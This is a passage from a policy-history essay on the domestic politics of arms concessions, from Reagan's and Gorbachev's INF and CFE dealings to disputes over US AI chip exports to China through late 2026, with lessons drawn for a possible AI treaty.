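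Reagan did have to make a concession, though to the Democrats, who controlled the Senate. They rushed the treaty through in time for a summit in Moscow. In return, according to *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* in the Los Angeles Times, they won a condition that no president could change the Senate's understanding of a treaty without its consent. They were worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile defence, because his administration had tried to reinterpret a 1972 treaty to allow tests of it. Reagan complained that the condition might be unconstitutional.

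Reagan's own career suffered little. He couldn't run again, and Bush won both the nomination and the presidency. The treaty helped Reagan recover from the Iran-Contra affair, in which his staff had secretly sold arms to Iran and sent the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Granieri notes that Reagan left office with the highest final approval rating of any president since the 1940s.

The INF Treaty was also easier to defend than SALT II, so Reagan's advantage as a hawk explains only part of its success. It abolished weapons where SALT II had mostly capped them, about two thirds of the missiles it destroyed were Soviet, and Gorbachev was far more popular in the West than Brezhnev. A President Mondale might have got the same text through the Senate, but he would probably have had to offer something in return for Weinberger's endorsement, if he could have got it at all.

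The attack on Reagan did not persuade Gorbachev that Reagan was sincere, either. Gorbachev made the treaty possible in February 1987, when he agreed to separate the intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over SDI. Only after that did the attacks come: *National Review* published its cover three months later, and the Anti-Appeasement Alliance formed in December. Gorbachev had his own reasons to want a treaty, and he had to overcome opponents in the Soviet military.

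Rivals may discount claims about each other's political troubles at home. Miller describes how Soviet officials privately told the Carter administration that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" for an earlier draft agreement and could not easily accept Carter's revisions. The claim may have been true, but it was also convenient to make in a negotiation.

### Restraint in the language of strength

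By the spring of 1979 Carter's officials had largely stopped talking about friendship and were presenting SALT II as a cheaper way to stay strong. In one speech reprinted by the Office of the Historian, the speaker argued that the country would need all its planned increases in defence spending even with the treaty, and many more without it. The change came too late to alter Carter's reputation, and it gave Moscow less reason to see the treaty as a sign of goodwill.

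Reagan did not need to change his vocabulary, because he had used "peace through strength" for years and could present the treaty as the purpose of his military build-up. When he left for the Moscow summit in May 1988, he said in a *Radio Address to the Nation* (1988) that relations had improved on the basis of "frankness and realism". Carter had hoped for roughly the same improvement, but Reagan described it in words that conservatives found harder to attack.

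A rival can learn little about a leader's intentions from the phrase "peace through strength," because a president could use it whether he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons or dominate the Soviet Union. The historian Melvyn Leffler, whom Granieri quotes, credits Reagan's evident goodwill and his wish to get rid of nuclear weapons with reassuring Gorbachev. Strength sometimes had the opposite effect. Reagan thought of SDI as a shield that would make nuclear weapons useless, but in Moscow it looked like either a colossal waste or preparation for a first strike.

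Tough talk did cause friction. In April 1988, with the Senate about to debate the treaty, Reagan gave a speech in Springfield, Massachusetts, in which he doubted that Soviet troops would really leave Afghanistan. Gorbachev complained angrily to George Shultz, the secretary of state, about such "sermons", and warned that they could halt progress. But according to *Accounts of U.S.-Soviet Rift Overstated* in the Los Angeles Times, Soviet officials implied that Reagan was trying to please his right wing, and the Americans suspected that Gorbachev was showing Kremlin hardliners how tough he was. At the same meeting, Gorbachev proposed a private dinner for the two leaders and their wives. By the end of May, in a summit record held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, he was speaking of the "powerful momentum" of the two governments' consultations. Rivals who understand each other's domestic audiences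 can evidently ignore a lot of harsh language, though they may ignore friendly language for the same reason.

A leader can also claim that the rival gave way first. Time wrote that Reagan "stuck to his guns for six years" until Moscow agreed, and in 1992 Bush was still crediting "peace through strength" with ending the arms race. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, reports that Gorbachev and two of his senior advisers denied that American military power had intimidated them. Each side had an obvious motive for its account. Of Reagan's themes, the claim that the rival gave way first probably does the most harm to efforts to reassure that rival. If American leaders believe that pressure produced the last Soviet concession, Moscow should expect more pressure, and Soviet hardliners can accuse their own leader of surrender.

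"Trust but verify", a Russian proverb Reagan repeated so often that Gorbachev teased him about it, did much less damage. The phrase let Reagan sign a treaty without vouching for Soviet honesty. It might have sounded insulting if only one side had faced inspections, but the treaty allowed each country to make up to 20 short-notice visits a year at first, and to station inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile plants. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspections came from the Soviet side. The inspections gave each government evidence about the other's missiles that didn't depend on how leaders spoke, though they couldn't show what either government meant to do with the forces it kept.

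New weapons are a more serious problem than any phrase, because they change what a rival has to fear. Carter disliked raising defence spending, so his willingness to do it showed how much he wanted SALT II, but the money bought military power that threatened the country he was trying to reassure. Kreps and colleagues find no sign that Moscow objected to the increases Carter and Obama offered, perhaps because it expected them and valued the treaties mainly for making American forces predictable. A rival can tolerate a side payment for those reasons without concluding that the other side has become less hostile.

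An AI treaty might carry a higher premium than these did. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups lobby over arms control, whereas many lobby over trade agreements, and each may want something. AI is closer to trade, because chipmakers, cloud companies and AI laboratories all have money at stake. The obvious way to win over hawks would be to offer an exemption or extra funds for military AI. The Senate could allow a new missile without raising the number of bombers, but a model trained under a military exemption might have the same abilities that a pause was supposed to delay, so the exemption could undo the concession it was meant to win support for.

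## Gorbachev's arms concessions and the Soviet hardliners

Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles under the INF Treaty as Ronald Reagan did. He had no independent legislature to persuade, but as general secretary of the Communist Party from March 1985, he answered to the Politburo, the small group of party leaders who ran the country, and to the larger Central Committee. Nikita Khrushchev, an earlier Soviet leader, had cut the army's manpower and budget, and the generals did nothing to save him when party leaders removed him in 1964.

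Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* finds no opposition to arms talks in the Politburo when Gorbachev took over, and traces much of the support for them to the military's General Staff. Its chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had a few experts secretly draft the plan for abolishing nuclear weapons that Gorbachev announced in January 1986. According to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, the drafters thought Washington would almost certainly refuse. But Gorbachev was serious about the plan, and his spokesman Andrei Grachev later argued that he had trapped the generals into supporting deep cuts by adopting their own proposal. Resistance grew when he made offers that the generals had not proposed, or that Washington was likely to accept.

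### Eighteen months without nuclear tests

In August 1985 Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration kept testing, but Gorbachev repeatedly extended the moratorium with nothing in return. When he extended it in August 1986, he admitted that letters from worried citizens had a "tone of alarm", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. The CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) reports that Akhromeyev spoke of the ban's "military costs", and that officers who showed Western journalists around the test facilities that September were openly unhappy about it.

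In December 1986 the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, and four other officials proposed resuming nuclear tests. In the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), they counted 23 American tests since the moratorium began and warned that extending it might harm Soviet security. They hoped to keep some diplomatic credit by waiting for the first American test of 1987 and offering to stop again whenever the United States did.

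The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Plan A-Tests but Make New Offer* reported that a Soviet spokesman, Gennady Gerasimov, told American television viewers that Gorbachev had given in to military pressure after 560 days of the Soviet test ban and 25 American explosions. "Pressure" may be too strong, because the officials who signed the December proposal to resume testing included two of Gorbachev's own appointees, Lev Zaikov and Anatoly Dobrynin. Still, the first test, on 26 February 1987, had a domestic purpose. A well-placed Soviet source quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *End to Soviet test ban* called it mainly a "political explosion", because Gorbachev needed to show strength.

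Gorbachev kept his job easily, but the testing moratorium ended because the United States refused to join it. As with the leaders Colaresi studied, the political damage depended on what the rival did, and critics at home could cite a growing number of American tests. If a government paused AI training alone, its critics could similarly count each stronger model a rival laboratory released.

### The Oka missile

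On the day of that first test, the Politburo approved another concession. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet defence ministry had agreed to give up intermediate-range missiles only as part of a package that also limited long-range weapons and Reagan's missile defence plan. Gorbachev now dropped that condition, a step Savranskaya and Blanton describe as a unilateral concession. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, formally proposed the change, although he had criticised Gorbachev after both summits with Reagan for being too conciliatory. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev had probably settled the matter before the session. Sokolov also spoke in favour, which put two likely critics on record as supporters.

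In April, by contrast, Gorbachev kept the critics out of the room. Secretary of State George Shultz came to Moscow and pressed him to include in the treaty the SS-23, a new mobile missile that the Soviets called the Oka. The treaty was to cover missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres, and the Soviets had tested the Oka to only 400. Shultz warned that if Moscow kept the missile, the United States would have to deploy something similar in Europe. Gorbachev complained that the Americans kept extracting concessions, and Shultz replied, "I'm weeping for you." Gorbachev then agreed to include the Oka.

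Akhromeyev normally attended such talks, but Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, invited him only after the discussion had moved on to other weapons. Press coverage the next day made it look as though Akhromeyev had been there throughout. Two days later Gorbachev told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty" and didn't mention what he had conceded. He didn't tell the Politburo about the decision until 9 July.

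The decision to give up the Oka deprived the army of 239 modern missiles. Sokolov called it a "state crime" inside the Central Committee building. According to Akhromeyev's memoirs, party officials threatened to discipline officers who criticised the decision at party meetings, and the military gave in only about a week before Gorbachev and Reagan signed the treaty in December. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The generals minded that imbalance less than the loss of the Oka, because the treaty also removed the American Pershing II missiles, which could hit Soviet targets with very little warning.

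The hardliners' case over the Oka was weaker than they made it sound. Soviet files from October 1987, which Savranskaya and Blanton found in an American archive, list the range of a modified Oka as up to 600 kilometres, which the treaty covered. The officials who drafted the papers advised against telling the Americans. Only a small circle of commanders and designers knew about this range, so most officers probably believed that Gorbachev had given away a missile the treaty didn't cover, and their resentment harmed him just as much whether or not they were right.

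### How Gorbachev kept the generals quiet

In late May 1987 a 19-year-old West German, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed next to Red Square. Within two days Gorbachev had removed Defence Minister Sokolov and the head of the air defence forces. No defence minister had been sacked since 1957, according to Time's *Soviet Union Kremlin Prop Wash*. Rust's flight let Gorbachev remove an opponent of the Oka decision for a reason unrelated to arms control.

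Gorbachev replaced Sokolov with Dmitry Yazov, who, according to the CIA, was the most junior of 14 deputy ministers. Yazov had never served in the General Staff and knew little about arms control, so he depended on Gorbachev. The CIA saw his promotion as one step in a longer campaign. Even before Rust's flight, Gorbachev had replaced more than a third of the top command. He also took advice on arms control from civilian scientists and let newspapers expose waste and corruption in the armed forces, which they had rarely covered before.

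Gorbachev also had some luck with timing. Arms factories had received heavy investment before he took office and could already produce most of the weapons the military expected up to 1989. He could therefore move new investment to civilian industry without depriving the army of much in the short run. The factories' managers still resisted, and according to one Soviet official they fought harder than the generals, because they had built their careers on new weapons. Akhromeyev liked the idea of better consumer goods but feared that making televisions in arms plants would mean worse tanks later.

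In October 1987 the CIA concluded that angry officers could not threaten Gorbachev without help from the party officials who supervised them and the KGB, which spied on them. It thought the greater danger was that his political rivals would exploit the army's discontent. The CIA expected the pressure on him to grow by 1990, when the leadership would have to draft the next five-year plan.

Gorbachev's methods left him more exposed once that pressure came. Yazov owed him his position but had no following among the officers. Because Gorbachev had kept Akhromeyev out of the Oka decision, he could not credibly share the blame for it with the General Staff. Threats of party discipline worked only while people feared the party. The Los Angeles Times' *Critics Scarce as Soviets Open INF 'Hearings'* reports that when the Soviet parliament held televised hearings on the INF Treaty in early 1988, Yazov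 and the party's second in command, Yegor Ligachev, defended it against unnamed critics. A year later Gorbachev let voters elect most of a new Congress of People's Deputies. The published *Transcript of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1989) begins with an editors' note describing the leadership's "thinly veiled sense of shock" at the results. The new Congress met on live television, and the treaty's critics there were identified by name.

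### Troop cuts and relabelled tanks

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, again without asking for anything in return. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, he also promised to remove 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union, and to disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, counts this among the signals that American officials read correctly.

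The Politburo had agreed to the cuts on 3 November with no recorded objection, although Yazov was present. Chernyaev's notes in *Transcript of Politburo Conversation* (1988) record the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, warning "very tensely" that without lower military spending the next five-year plan would fail and living standards could not rise. Akhromeyev stepped down as chief of the General Staff as Gorbachev announced the cuts. Many people took his departure as a protest, though he stayed on as an adviser.

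The army resisted the next concession more quietly. In November 1990, 22 countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural mountains and required countries to destroy any excess. Before the signing, the Soviet high command moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. The Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*, a congressional report, attributes this partly to withdrawals from Eastern Europe and partly to the wish to save equipment from destruction. The high command also transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and created a new coastal defence force, then argued that the treaty did not cover naval units.

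| Soviet equipment west of the Urals | July 1988 | Declared in November 1990 | Relabelled as naval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 933 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 13,828 | 1,080 |
| Armoured vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 1,725 |

American officials at first thought the Soviet figures omitted 20,000 to 40,000 items. Later intelligence lowered the estimate to 2,000 or 3,000. Shevardnadze had already disclosed the move beyond the Urals a month before the signing. The relabelled weapons were a small part of the total, but the dispute over them nearly ended the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists describes a December 1990 meeting at which Yazov refused to discuss them and the American negotiator, James Woolsey, told him that Washington would accept his position "over my dead body". In February President George H. W. Bush's administration announced that it would not send the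 treaty to the Senate.

Gorbachev ended the dispute in May 1991 by sending Mikhail Moiseyev, who had succeeded Akhromeyev as chief of the General Staff, to Washington with orders not to come home without a settlement. Yazov had told Moiseyev that he, too, would give way only over his dead body, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. Under the compromise, the naval units kept their weapons, but Moscow counted them towards its limits and promised to destroy an equal number elsewhere. It also pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons it had moved east. The generals had held up the treaty for months and gained very little, but they had given Washington reason to doubt whether Gorbachev could make his own army comply with agreements he signed.

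### Shevardnadze and the colonels

By the end of 1990 some of Gorbachev's loudest critics belonged to Soyuz ("Union"), a faction of the Congress. Its leader, Colonel Viktor Alksnis, claimed the support of more than a fifth of the 2,250 deputies, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Another Soyuz colonel said that Shevardnadze's foreign policy went against the state's interests. Soyuz deputies repeatedly demanded to know why Shevardnadze had agreed to scrap the Oka missiles. In his memoirs Shevardnadze told them to ask Akhromeyev, who he said had sat beside Gorbachev during the talks on those missiles. Transcripts of the talks show that Akhromeyev had not yet arrived.

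Shevardnadze resigned before the Congress on 20 December 1990. He began by saying that he knew why a particular group of deputies had insisted that he speak (Shevardnadze, 1990, *Shevardnadze Resigns*). He warned that reformers had scattered and that "a dictatorship is coming", in the translation printed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Shevardnadze Steps Down, Warning of Soviet Dictatorship*. He had also prepared a longer speech, never delivered, which the Los Angeles Times (1990) describes as a passionate defence of the policies that had ended the Cold War and led Moscow to accept an independent Eastern Europe and a united Germany. By then he was being held responsible for these policies as well as for the missile.

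Shevardnadze had drawn much of the criticism that might otherwise have fallen on Gorbachev, and when he resigned, Gorbachev lost one of his closest allies. Yet Soyuz's programme at the time was almost entirely domestic. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *How the Estonian Press Covered the Resignation* lists presidential rule, labour discipline, ration coupons, a campaign against crime, restored trade between the republics and a quick treaty to hold the Union together. The list does not include cancelling an arms agreement. Soyuz threatened to demand Gorbachev's resignation over his failure to stabilise the country's politics and economy.

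### What brought Gorbachev down

On 19 August 1991 a self-appointed emergency committee held Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Its members included Yazov, KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov, and Oleg Baklanov, who had overseen the defence industry for the party. The generals now had the KGB support that the CIA had said they would need. Akhromeyev returned from holiday to help the committee and killed himself after the coup collapsed.

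Despite the names on this list, the timing of the coup suggests that the plotters were reacting to a new union treaty rather than to the arms concessions. Gorbachev and Bush had signed START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, on 31 July, and nobody moved against him. The plotters acted the day before several republics were due to sign the union treaty, which would have transferred much of Moscow's power to the republics. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of the First Extraordinary Session of the Supreme Soviet* (1991), a speaker in the Russian parliament asks, with the coup still under way, why this signing had frightened the plotters so much. Yazov had publicly urged people to vote for a renewed Union in the March referendum, which six republics boycotted, according to notes published by the Latin American defence network RESDAL. He had defended the INF Treaty and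 tolerated the troop cuts and the CFE compromise, but he turned on Gorbachev when the Soviet state was about to break up.

The weak economy hurt Gorbachev more directly than the arms treaties did, and the treaties did little to improve it. Soviet growth had already fallen from 4% a year between 1966 and 1975 to 2.2% in the early 1980s. The CIA estimated that long-range nuclear weapons took only about a tenth of defence spending, and converting arms factories to civilian production was slow. Consumers therefore noticed no improvement, even though officers had immediately lost missiles and careers. In 1987, the CIA had predicted that Gorbachev could probably maintain his security policy if the economy improved, but might have to retreat if it did not.

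The loss of Eastern Europe is harder to separate from the arms concessions. Gorbachev announced the withdrawal of tank divisions from three countries less than a year before their communist governments fell, and an angry officer could easily see giving up the Oka missiles, withdrawing the divisions and accepting German unification as one long retreat. Losing the alliance and East Germany was also a concession to the West, and it probably turned more people against him than losing 239 missiles.

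The hardliners' August 1991 coup failed within three days without removing Gorbachev, but it ruined what authority he had left. In December, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus replaced the Soviet Union with a loose Commonwealth of Independent States, and Gorbachev gave that as his reason for resigning (Gorbachev 1991, *Gorbachev Text*). His arms concessions had helped turn the coup's leaders against him. But between 1985 and 1989, when the concessions were new and the Union was not yet in danger, those same people complained and obstructed but obeyed. They would probably have continued to do so if the Union had held, and some of them might well have attempted a coup to save it even if he had made no arms concessions.

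### The dovish autocrat and the hawkish democrat

Gorbachev is the main evidence for Goldfien's claim that doves make better peacemakers where voters cannot remove them. Voters' suspicion of doves has little effect in such countries, so the leader's desire for peace matters most. The most promising pair is therefore a dovish autocrat and a hawkish democrat, and each should prefer the other to the alternatives.

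Elected doves often give hawks a place in their governments to reassure critics, as Jimmy Carter did when he kept Edward Rowny on at the SALT II talks. Gorbachev instead moved Gromyko out of the foreign ministry within months of taking power and surrounded himself with people who shared his views. American officials took this as a sign that he could carry out what he agreed to. Jack Matlock, who handled Soviet affairs at the White House, called it a "brilliant tactical move". Richard Nixon visited Gorbachev in July 1986 and urged him to deal with Reagan rather than wait for a softer president. Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that Americans trusted him.

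Goldfien does not discuss the coup. It doesn't strictly contradict the theory, which concerns who can make peace, not what happens to them afterwards. Goldfien's other dovish autocrat, Anwar Sadat of Egypt, ignored the resignations of several ministers and made peace with Israel in 1979. Soldiers from his own army assassinated him in 1981, and the peace held. Neither man fell only because of his concessions, and two cases can't establish a pattern. But leaders who don't have to worry about voters may still risk a coup or assassination, and a cautious autocrat might decline a good deal for that reason.

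The Oka dispute more directly challenges Goldfien's argument about elites. Goldfien accepts that powerful insiders constrained Gorbachev, but argues that such people are well informed, so a dove doesn't need a hawk's reputation to convince them. The Soviet generals were well informed, since a few knew more about the Oka's range than the treaty negotiators did. They opposed the decision anyway, because they valued the missile and expected to be consulted. Gromyko and Ligachev also doubted Gorbachev because he seemed too hopeful about the Americans, which is much the same reason voters doubt doves. A general secretary with a tougher reputation might have had less need to hide the decision from the Politburo for almost three months.

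Goldfien also classifies each country by its political system in the year the leader took office, which for Gorbachev was 1985. By 1990 Gorbachev could no longer silence his critics as a dictator would. Elected deputies attacked him on television, and he had no popular mandate to match theirs because the Congress, not the voters, had elected him president. If Goldfien's argument holds for dovish autocrats, it holds best early in their rule, before reform or economic failure gives their opponents a platform.

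The rival of such a leader therefore gains more from concessions that a successor cannot easily reverse. The Soviet Union finished destroying its INF missiles in the spring of 1991, about three months before the coup, so the plotters could not have restored them even if they had won.

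## "Soft on China" attacks over AI chip exports, 2023–2026

AI chip exports to China are the nearest thing to an AI concession that American politicians have fought over. Between 2023 and 2026, critics in both parties accused two presidents of letting China have too much. These disputes can't show directly what would happen to a president who slowed American AI, because selling chips helps a rival without restraining American AI, and the motives are partly commercial. The sales earn money for American chipmakers and, under Donald Trump, for the American government.

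Most of the fight concerned Nvidia, which designs the most sought-after AI chips. The US government has tried for years to keep Nvidia's best products out of China so that the Chinese military does not benefit from them.

### Biden's loopholes, 2023

In October 2022 President Joe Biden's Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. The rule applied only to chips that exceeded both a limit on computing power and a limit on how fast a chip exchanges data with the chips around it. Nvidia slowed the data links, kept most of the computing power and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later the department dropped the data link test and judged chips by their total computing power and their computing power per unit of chip area, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less computing power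 but plenty of fast memory, so it was poor at training AI models but good at running them.

Biden restricted AI chip exports to China, but Republicans attacked him for not going far enough. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House select committee on China, complained that the controls were full of loopholes. In December 2023 McCaul's committee published a critical review of the Commerce Department bureau that grants export licences. Chinese companies could also still use restricted chips by renting access over the internet to data centres abroad. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not take it up.

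The attacks did Biden little visible harm, and few voters in 2024 had probably heard of the H20. But they show that a leader can be accused of softness without conceding anything, as long as critics can point to something the rival still gets. Export controls always give critics such an example, because the government has to set a threshold and a chipmaker will design a product to fit just below it.

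### Trump's reversals on the H20, 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which amounted to a ban, and Nvidia warned investors that the change could cost it up to $5.5 billion. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, the administration said it would grant the licences after all. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

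Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the July decision by saying that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the aim was to keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. This argument may have helped with Republicans, but it was a poor way to reassure Beijing because it made the sale sound like a trap. Chinese officials soon discouraged companies from buying the chip.

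The criticism came from both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican who succeeded Gallagher on the China committee, objected in a letter to Lutnick, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, attacked the decision. After Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea that autumn, Senate Democrats made a broader criticism, accusing him of making concessions that left the United States no better off, according to New India Abroad's *Senators slam Trump's 'weak' China deal after Seoul meeting*. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said "Art of the Deal this was not".

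The most serious attempt to stop Trump was the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and supported by Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. It would have made chipmakers offer their advanced products to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and negotiators removed it from the final text in December 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

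### The H200 and a slow response in Congress

On 8 December 2025, as the GAIN AI Act was failing, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is several times as powerful as the H20, and this time the government's share would be 25%. Officials would consider applications case by case. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents later showed they had approved very large sales to Chinese companies.

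Republicans in Congress were slow to respond with legislation. Brian Mast, who now chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act to give Congress a say over such sales. His committee approved it overwhelmingly in January 2026, although David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, opposed it. In March the committee passed the Chip Security Act, which is meant to prevent smuggling.

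By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to add three export control measures to the coming year's defence bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That month the House passed its version of the bill by only 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Because the bill covered $1.15 trillion of military spending, the vote is weak evidence of members' views on chips, and nobody had to choose publicly between Trump and the China hawks.

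*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September both chipmakers were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions, and Warren was pressing Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations. The same campaign by Nvidia had succeeded a year earlier, and there was no obvious reason for it to fail this time.

Until November 2026, Trump had conceded much more than Biden and suffered very little for it politically. Republicans had attacked Biden for leaving gaps in controls that he was tightening. When Trump loosened the controls, a few Republicans wrote letters and bills, but their leaders let the White House remove the one measure that had passed a chamber. This looks like the hawk's advantage that Mattes and Weeks measured, since Trump's tariffs had given him a record of confronting China, but party loyalty explains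 it at least as well. Republicans had reasons to spare Trump that had nothing to do with China. The experiments suggest that a Democrat with a hawkish reputation would also have had some protection, but no such Democrat has licensed the H200, so there is no case to compare.

It also helped Trump that the issue was chip exports. The Commerce Department approves chip licences one at a time and usually in private, without the signing ceremony and Senate vote that come with an arms treaty. Trump needed no new law, just as Nixon had needed none to relax trade with China in 1969. The people who gained from the sales were rich and well organised, while those who lost were a diffuse public that might one day face a better-armed China.

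### The Nvidia affair, November 2026

In early November 2026, journalists reported that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. American authorities suspect her of spying for the Chinese government, and suspect Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Jensen Huang says he does not believe she is one. He resigned on 12 November.

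That day Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a "developing consensus" in Congress favoured limiting chip exports to China. AsiaOne's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that lawmakers were pressing colleagues to pass at least four chip bills, and that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out. Critics blamed him for the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist.

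Trump wanted Huang back. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called Huang twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board. Nash reports that Trump also assured the board that Huang was no risk to national security. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, 11 days after he had left. This did not close the matter in Congress, where lawmakers now had reason to ask why the White House had intervened for Huang, as well as how chips were reaching China.

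The administration had meanwhile imposed new curbs on AI chips just before Trump met Xi at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in mid-November. The timing recalls Carter's approval of the MX missile just before he signed SALT II. A president about to appear with a rival has an obvious reason to look tough first, although the curbs may have resulted from the smuggling investigations and had nothing to do with the summit. Xi still met Trump, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts thought the curbs could strain relations afterwards, as could an unfinished tariff deal and the changing politics of Washington. Nash writes that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms by the end of November.

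Huang answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors on 1 December. In his opening statement, published by CBS News as *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026), he denied giving Alice Huang confidential information. According to the Republican majority's summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed and did not know that the Chinese military used Nvidia's products. Mast accused him of "willful blindness", a phrase CBS News used in the headline *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). The committees had an interest in making him look bad, but others can check their account against the transcript, which the committees released three days later,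 as ABC News reported in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released* (2026).

Huang made the admission that mattered most for policy in public on 3 December, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. His admission makes it difficult to oppose a law that would track them. Nvidia had already moved partway toward tracking that Monday, when it said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that lets American officials check where the processors are.

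Republicans criticized Huang as harshly as Democrats did. Katie Britt of Alabama suggested that arrogance caused his mistakes, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the committee's chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". According to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Crashes Out After Senators Grill Jensen Huang* (2026), Warren asked why the government had let Nvidia profit at the expense of national security. She also pointed out that both Trump and Lutnick's family firm had owned Nvidia stock. Trump mocked some of the senators online and called Huang the "Babe Ruth" of the chip industry.

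The committee also voted to let Scott subpoena Lutnick if he fails to testify on 17 December. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, proposed the motion, and nobody audibly opposed it. Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, call the affair one of the few issues on which Senate Republicans have broadly defied Trump. They also report that people within the administration believed Lutnick had delayed action against Megaspeed. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on television that his department and others had agreed to put the company on a national security list but that Commerce "has the pen". Andy Kim, a Democratic senator, said Nvidia's general counsel had testified to shaping export rules before Commerce issued them and to sharing drafts with Chinese companies. Lutnick has not yet given his account.

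### What the four bills would do

By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put three of the chip bills into the final defence bill, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. This was the first time he had signalled support for the three bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of 5 December, negotiators had not published the final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

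| Bill | What it would do | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Leaders have agreed to put it in the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Leaders have agreed to put it in the defence bill |
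| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking tools in China | Leaders have agreed to put it in the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad | Not one of the three, but the AI Overwatch text includes a provision on the same problem |

The AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell chip exports is stronger than its 30-day window for congressional review. Blackwell chips are one generation ahead of the H200, so the ban would stop Trump from making a larger concession but would not end the one he has made. To block H200 sales, Congress would have to use the review window, which resembles its power to review foreign arms sales. Trump overcame that power in 2019, when he vetoed resolutions that both chambers had passed against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates,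 and the Senate lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him. A president determined to license the H200 could probably use the veto in the same way.

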